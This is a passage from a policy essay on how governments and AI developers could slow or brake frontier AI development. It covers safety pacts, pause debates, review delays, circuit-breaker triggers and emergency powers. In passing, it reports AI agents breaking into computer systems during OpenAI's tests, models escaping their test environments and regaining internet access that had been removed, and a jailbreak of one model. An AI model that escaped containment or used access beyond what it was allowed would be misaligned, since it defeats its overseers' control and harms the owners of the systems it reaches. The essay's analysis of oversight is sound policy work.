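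Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Pachocki's plan reduces the antitrust risk by letting each company adopt the limits individually, since companies that make similar decisions independently are not conspiring. They would still have to be careful about what they said to one another beforehand. Alternatively, the Defense Production Act allows the president to authorize voluntary agreements among companies for national defense and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. A law imposing the same waiting period on every developer would be simpler, because it would require no agreement between them.

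There is good reason to keep the competition rules in place even for safety pacts, because a few developers that met privately to slow research could also agree to keep prices high or new rivals out. If the government approved a pact, it could require published terms, an outside observer at meetings and an expiry date.

### Halt, slow down or carry on

People who want a full stop think Amodei's plan misjudges the danger. Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and objected that Amodei wanted to slow to 50 when the driver should stop. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) revises the 50 to 85 because of the 14-day wait. Even if six more generations of models came before the most dangerous stage, six such waits would total only 84 days.

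The metaphor assumes that nobody can learn where the edge is while the car is moving. Amodei replies that the models themselves provide evidence, and that AI can be safe if developers build it carefully. He also considers a halt infeasible, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the size of the risk and how much researchers can learn in time. Anthropic has not said what evidence would persuade it to stop. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei's confidence rests more on assertion than argument.

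Opponents of both positions usually raise China first. President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Parekh recounts that Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed with Amodei's first essay, while the heads of several other companies endorsed it within hours.

This objection is stronger against long delays than short ones. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 60-day wait that delayed American developers by four months would use up much of that lead, but probably not all. A cap that delayed them by a year could eliminate it unless China also slowed down, and an indefinite halt by the United States alone certainly would. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to slow China, such as chip controls,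 and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The China objection is therefore a good reason to make long halts depend on an agreement, but not a good reason to reject every delay.

Slowing AI development also harms people who would have benefited from it sooner. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a great many people could die because of a one-year slowdown. A brake that exempted medical uses of existing models would reduce this harm but not remove it, because some cures may need better models. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

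Others suspect the leading companies' motives. A personal blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), calls it "pretty convenient" for Anthropic if its competitors pause while it keeps earning billions of dollars. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that Anthropic's June proposal was not a genuine call to slow down. Anthropic later decided to postpone its own training, which is some evidence against that view.

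The rules themselves are a stronger reason to worry about entrenchment. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, so an established company could earn more while slowing down. A new company with few customers might use 90 percent of its computing power for research and have no other use for it, so the cap could put it out of business. Lawmakers could avoid this by capping only frontier developers and letting smaller ones catch up to an agreed level of capability.

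### Agreements between governments

Governments have agreed on very little that could slow AI. During Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. If an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, officials could use the hotline to explain that it was an accident and share what they knew about stopping it. Neither government would be obliged to shut the agent down, and either could refuse to answer a call. China's defense minister declined a call from the Pentagon in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

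Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wants an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards, according to Roll Call. Inspections would be a much larger concession than a hotline because each country would have to let the other's experts into laboratories that also do military work. The Casar–Sanders bill would direct the new AI department to work with the State Department toward an international ban on superintelligence. Casar says some critics, including people in the tech industry, oppose any mandatory American pause until such an agreement exists.

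On November 30, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact." He wants governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and has warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

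The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a better forum for this than a group of democracies. But it works by consensus and its declarations have no legal force, so either country could weaken the text or ignore it afterward. None of the four subjects is a brake, though human oversight could become one if the compact specified who must be able to stop a training run and when. Disclosing incidents would help even without that, because governments need to know what has gone wrong before they can agree on what should trigger a halt.

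Britain could set an example through its own law, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. In September, a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham thinks international principles should come first, so Britain may ask other governments to accept checks that its own law does not yet require.

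## How quickly divided authority can act

Burnham's compact is a project for 2027, and developers will probably release several more generations of models before governments agree on its wording. A common objection to sharing power over AI among legislatures, agencies, auditors and courts is that it causes delay. Dividing authority slows some stages of the response to a dangerous model more than others. Someone has to detect the problem and assess its severity. Someone with authority then has to decide what to do and enforce the decision, and the people it affects may appeal.

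| What happened | Main stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's engineers saw signs of the break-ins and later understood them | Detection | May to July 2026 | About 2 months |
| METR reviewed the risks from Anthropic's mid-July models | Assessment | July to November 2026 | Nearly 4 months |
| California's governor ordered recommendations and published them | Assessment | September 18 to November 18, 2026 | 61 days |
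| The EU AI Act went from proposal to enforcement powers over frontier models | Decision and enforcement | April 21, 2021 to August 2, 2026 | 5 years and 3 months |
| The US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then lifted the controls | Enforcement and reversal | June 12 to June 30, 2026 | 18 days |
| Anthropic sued in California and won a preliminary injunction | Appeal | March 9 to March 26, 2026 | 17 days |
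| The same judge decided the whole case | Appeal | March 9 to August 27, 2026 | 171 days |
| The D.C. Circuit ruled on the other designation | Appeal | March 9 to September 25, 2026 | 200 days |

Judge Lin took ten times as long to decide Anthropic's case as to suspend the government's actions. The suspension protected the company while she studied the evidence, which reduced the harm from the slow decision.

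The 61-day figure understates how long California took to act. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) set a deadline of November 16 for the recommendations, and officials roughly met it. But the order revived parts of SB 1047, a bill that Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The order also requires officials to carry out two new laws on private verifiers and auditors, but gives them until May 2027 for the first and December 2027 for the second.

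The European Union used some of its five years to improve the law. The European Commission's original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT came out 19 months after the proposal. Lawmakers added those rules during the negotiations, so a law passed sooner might have left out the models that now matter most.

### What a delay costs

METR measures AI progress with time horizons. It records how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software and research, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. If a task takes a person time *t*, METR estimates a model's chance of success as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* reflects how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 27 hours, which models usually finish much faster.

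*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that growth continues during a delay of *d* months, horizons multiply by 2^(*d*/3.6), which is about 1.5 for two months, 1.8 for three months and 10 for twelve.

Horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.5 over OpenAI's two months of confusion or California's 61 days, 3.5 over the D.C. Circuit's 200 days, and 16 over the 14 months between California's order and its last deadline. The formula does not work for the whole history of the EU AI Act, because horizons grew more slowly in the Act's early years.

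The growth rate is more reliable than any single model's score. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from under two hours to more than 20. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, although counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If the doubling time were off by 10 percent, horizons would grow by a factor of between about 8 and 13 during a twelve-month delay.

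However, multiplying the time horizon by the same factor is not always equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This casts more doubt on comparisons with older models than on projections from today's models, whose horizons are well past 30 minutes.

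Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a more serious objection, using internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not affect the formula, since both horizons would still double at the same rate. But Naam also reports that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. A two-month delay may therefore matter less for messy real work than the factor of 1.5 implies.

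The formula could also understate growth, because Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR considers a speedup of 1.3 to 3 times plausible and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, a two-month delay would multiply horizons by 2.2.

These factors don't measure danger. A model with ten times the horizon is not ten times as dangerous, and a model can become more dangerous with no change in its horizon if a thief steals its weights. Horizons also vary with the kind of work, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software. The factors are more useful for measuring how outdated a decision is. If an official takes six months to act on a test result, the newest models can by then complete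 tasks about three times as long as the tested model could.

### Two clocks and review debt

Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish two figures for each new generation of models. The build clock measures the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The check clock measures how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review that it defined in advance. The team can complete this review without understanding every part of the model, so the check clock doesn't measure how long understanding takes.

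If checking a system takes longer than building it, that is a warning sign but does not prove that anyone has lost control. Rosenbacke and colleagues worry more about review debt, which accumulates when a developer trains or releases a new generation before anyone has properly assessed the problems found in the previous one.

Suppose a developer finishes a model every four months and a single team needs six months to review each one. The team finishes its first review six months after the model is ready. It cannot start the second until then, so it finishes that one eight months after the second model is ready. By the sixth model, the lag is 16 months. A second team would eliminate the backlog, but each review would still end two months after the developer had finished the next model. To avoid that delay, either each review has to become faster or the developer has to wait.

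Rosenbacke and colleagues would have each developer publish a rule stating what reviewers must complete before the developer takes its next major step. The rule might require certain tests, an explanation of every serious incident, and either an answer to each important doubt or a decision to accept it. A developer could abuse the rule by accepting every doubt, so it would work best if a named executive had to accept each one in writing.

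Developers could also manipulate the clocks by starting the build clock late or declaring a review finished too soon. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that an outside supervisor keep both clocks and the original logs. Until such a supervisor exists, a developer could publish its own figures without waiting for its rivals.

### Saving time without removing checks

Reviewers can work at the same time. If three agencies need 30, 45 and 60 days, they take 135 days one after another but 60 days in parallel. At METR's growth rate, that means growth by a factor of 1.5 during the review instead of 2.3. Reviewers can also start early. The European Medicines Agency began examining data on Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID vaccine on October 6, 2020, while the main trial was still running, and recommended approval on December 21. Embedded evaluators could similarly examine unfinished models. Some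 of their work would be wasted if the model changed, but that is a small loss compared with months of delay.

Deadlines speed up an agency only if missing one has consequences. Kornbluh cites hazardous waste law as a precedent for default rules. In 1984, Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency a schedule for setting treatment standards and banned land disposal of any waste that still had no standard by the final deadline. This gave companies that produced the waste a reason to want the standards on time. The agency issued the last scheduled group of standards in May 1990, the month they were due.

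Developers would benefit from delay if they could release their models whenever CAISI missed a deadline, while opponents of AI would benefit if release were banned instead. A temporary set of strict but achievable safeguards would be a better default, because neither side would have much reason to obstruct the permanent rules.

In emergencies, the law can let officials act first and justify themselves soon afterward. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it expires within 14 days unless the judge finds good cause to extend it. The FAA can also immediately suspend an airline's or a pilot's certificate in an emergency. The holder then has 48 hours to dispute that there is an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board must rule on that point within five days and decide the full appeal within 60 days.

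If a similar law had governed June's action against Anthropic, the company could have had a ruling within about a week on whether there was an emergency. ARI's proposed 72-hour limit would have been even stricter, requiring officials to go to court by June 15. Such deadlines require a reviewer who already has technical staff and security clearances, because a judge with no experience of jailbreaks would probably trust the officials.

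### Circuit breakers and other triggers

Governments can save more time by making part of the decision before anything goes wrong. Stock exchanges do this with circuit breakers, which American exchanges adopted after the crash of October 1987. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. At 20 percent, it stops for the rest of the day. Trading stopped at the 7 percent limit on four days in March 2020 and resumed on schedule each time, without anyone having to decide during a panic whether to stop or restart it.

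An AI rule could similarly suspend a developer's tests for 24 hours if an agent gained unapproved internet access, and for a week if the agent regained access that the developer had removed. If the agent reached another company's systems, the suspension would last until an outside reviewer agreed to end it. Under this rule, the unauthorized traffic in May would have stopped OpenAI's tests whether or not its engineers understood the traffic.

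Triggers can become outdated. The first American circuit breakers halted trading when the Dow Jones index fell by a set number of points instead of a percentage. In 1988, the lowest trigger was 250 points, or about 12 percent. Exchanges later raised it to 350 points, but the index had risen so much that 350 points was less than 5 percent by the time trading stopped in October 1997. The exchanges switched to percentages the next year. A fixed compute threshold has the opposite problem because it gradually covers too little.

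A badly chosen trigger can also cause the rush it is meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5 percent fall and closed the market after 7 percent. Investors appear to have hurried to sell before the market closed, and regulators suspended the system within a week. Developers might hurry to finish a training run if they expected a brake to take effect soon. A rule that covered runs already under way would remove that incentive.

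The largest difference from stock exchanges is that everyone can see share prices, while the evidence of an AI agent's escape is in the developer's private logs. An automatic rule still works only if someone outside the company can see those logs or an employee is willing to report what they show.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) proposes another kind of trigger, which would bring a regulation into force once AI had made it cheap to follow. In its example, a rule on exporting risky models would begin a month after the commerce secretary found that software could identify the models the rule covers. The software would need error rates of at most 1 percent and could cost at most $10,000 per model. This would protect small companies from expensive paperwork. But LawAI concedes that a secretary who opposed the rule could delay the finding, and a model could become dangerous before such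 software existed. A backup date would address both problems.

### Preparing before deciding

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, April 2026) proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate it. They would hire experts, build secure testing facilities, protect whistleblowers, and require developers to report important information. Winter and Bullock argue that this preparation takes years, so a government that waits for proof of danger before starting will be too late to respond well.

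They expect most of the cost to fall on taxpayers rather than developers. For example, an abandoned federal rule would have required about five companies to send the government a report every few months. They accept that much of the money may be wasted, but argue that with transformative AI at stake, a program with only a 5 percent chance of helping would still be worth paying for.

Like ARI, Winter and Bullock want an agency to be able to update which models a law covers. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on another whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million, so the bill's definition would soon have been obsolete.

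Radical optionality would shorten detection and assessment, but someone would still have to decide when to stop preparing and act. In a June essay accompanying a legislative proposal from Anthropic, Dario Amodei argued that it was time to act. Anthropic had long supported disclosure laws, partly because they would allow a faster response later. Amodei now considered the dangers undeniable and feared that policy was at least a year behind. In August, after OpenAI's break-ins, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI called for mandatory incident reports, investigations, and a government ready to respond before the next major incident.

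These demands are compatible with radical optionality, but they show its weakness, which is that a government can always find a reason to gather more information before acting. Conditional rules, which Winter and Bullock also support, would help by committing the government to act once particular evidence appeared.

### Whether concentrated power is faster

The June export controls are the best evidence that concentrated power acts quickly. The executive branch issued them alone, and Anthropic shut off its models within hours. But the same executive branch was slow to build a regular process, since even a president who can order a halt alone needs many people to write a standard. The administration ordered a framework for testing frontier models on June 2 and still had not published it in October.

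Complete authority over the tests did not help OpenAI detect its agents' break-ins either. Concentrating authority can even slow detection by creating a single point of failure. At the start of the COVID pandemic, American laboratories depended on a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and many of the first kits were faulty. The FDA did not let laboratories use their own tests without prior authorization until February 29, 2020, more than three weeks after it had authorized the CDC's.

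Several decision-makers can be faster than one if any of them can act alone, but slower if all of them must agree. Suppose each of three bodies takes 30 days on average to act, and is equally likely to do so on any given day. If any one of them can order a developer to halt a model, the halt comes after about 10 days on average, because the quickest body determines the timing. If all three must agree before the developer can resume, permission takes about 55 days on average, because everyone waits for the slowest.

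This calculation assumes that the bodies act independently and have the same information. Giving several bodies the power to stop a model also produces more mistaken halts. Making halts expire quickly would limit the harm from those mistakes, and a single appeals body could allow a restart without waiting for all the bodies to consent.

American law largely does the opposite, because developers can train models by default and a new brake needs the consent of all three of Tsebelis's veto players. If Congress let any of several officials order a short halt, dividing authority would help the government act faster.

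### Discretion or rules in an emergency

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that judges and legislators should defer to the executive in emergencies because it has better information and can act quickly and secretly. In their view, procedures that usefully slow the government down in normal times become dangerous when people die because of delay. They accept that presidents will make mistakes, but doubt that judges could correct those mistakes without making as many of their own.

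Stephen Holmes disagrees in *In Case of Emergency* (2009). He points out that people who deal with emergencies for a living rely heavily on rules. Hospital staff check a patient's blood type before an urgent transfusion because people in a hurry make mistakes, and the check takes little time. Rules also save the time people would otherwise spend deciding who should do what. Officials who never have to explain themselves are also less likely to discover that they are wrong.

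Posner and Vermeule's argument is weaker for AI than for terrorism because developers, not the executive, have most of the relevant information. In June, the officials who learned of the Fable jailbreak had not taken part in the model's safety tests. A rule requiring them to consult the testers first might have delayed the shutdown by a few hours but could have prevented a mistake.

Rules also work best for emergencies that recur, and AI incidents are starting to recur. By late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI. In November, California's governor cited dozens of recent cases of models escaping their test environments. Officials know enough about these escapes to write down who must stop the tests, save the logs and warn the victims.

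Posner and Vermeule are right that nobody can write a rule for every danger. A law could therefore let an official respond to an unforeseen threat for a few days at most, with a written explanation to a court. Holmes's rules would govern familiar emergencies, and officials would use their discretion in other emergencies only until someone else had looked at the evidence.

### Emergency powers that do not end

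Governments may keep emergency powers long after the emergency ends. Posner and Vermeule doubt that this is a general pattern, because the United States lifted many wartime restrictions after the fighting stopped. But President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents were still renewing it in 2025.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was supposed to prevent states of emergency from continuing indefinitely. An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but the president can do so alone with a short notice, so the expiry date does little to limit the president's power. Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's agreement, until the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that this kind of procedure was unconstitutional. Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019, both houses voted to end President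 Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution.

A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date, gives the decision to the legislature instead, but the power may still continue. Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act in 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The law behind most American export controls lapsed in August 2001, but President Bush kept the controls in force by declaring an emergency. Presidents relied on that emergency until Congress passed a new law in 2018. A sunset clause in an AI law would have little effect if officials could use another power to do the same thing.

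Bruce Ackerman, another law professor, proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that emergency powers become harder to renew over time. After a brief initial period, a majority of the legislature could extend them for two months. Further extensions would require 60, then 70, then 80 percent. A small minority could eventually end the emergency, so the executive would have to keep persuading its opponents that the danger was real.

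Ackerman designed his requirement of rising majorities for terrorist attacks, where the immediate danger usually passes. A dangerous AI model may stay dangerous, and a minority of legislators friendly to its developer could force its release by blocking renewal. An AI law could keep the rising majorities for broad emergency powers over the industry, and let a court extend an order against a single model if officials produced new evidence each time. The developer could end such an order sooner by showing that it had fixed the problem.
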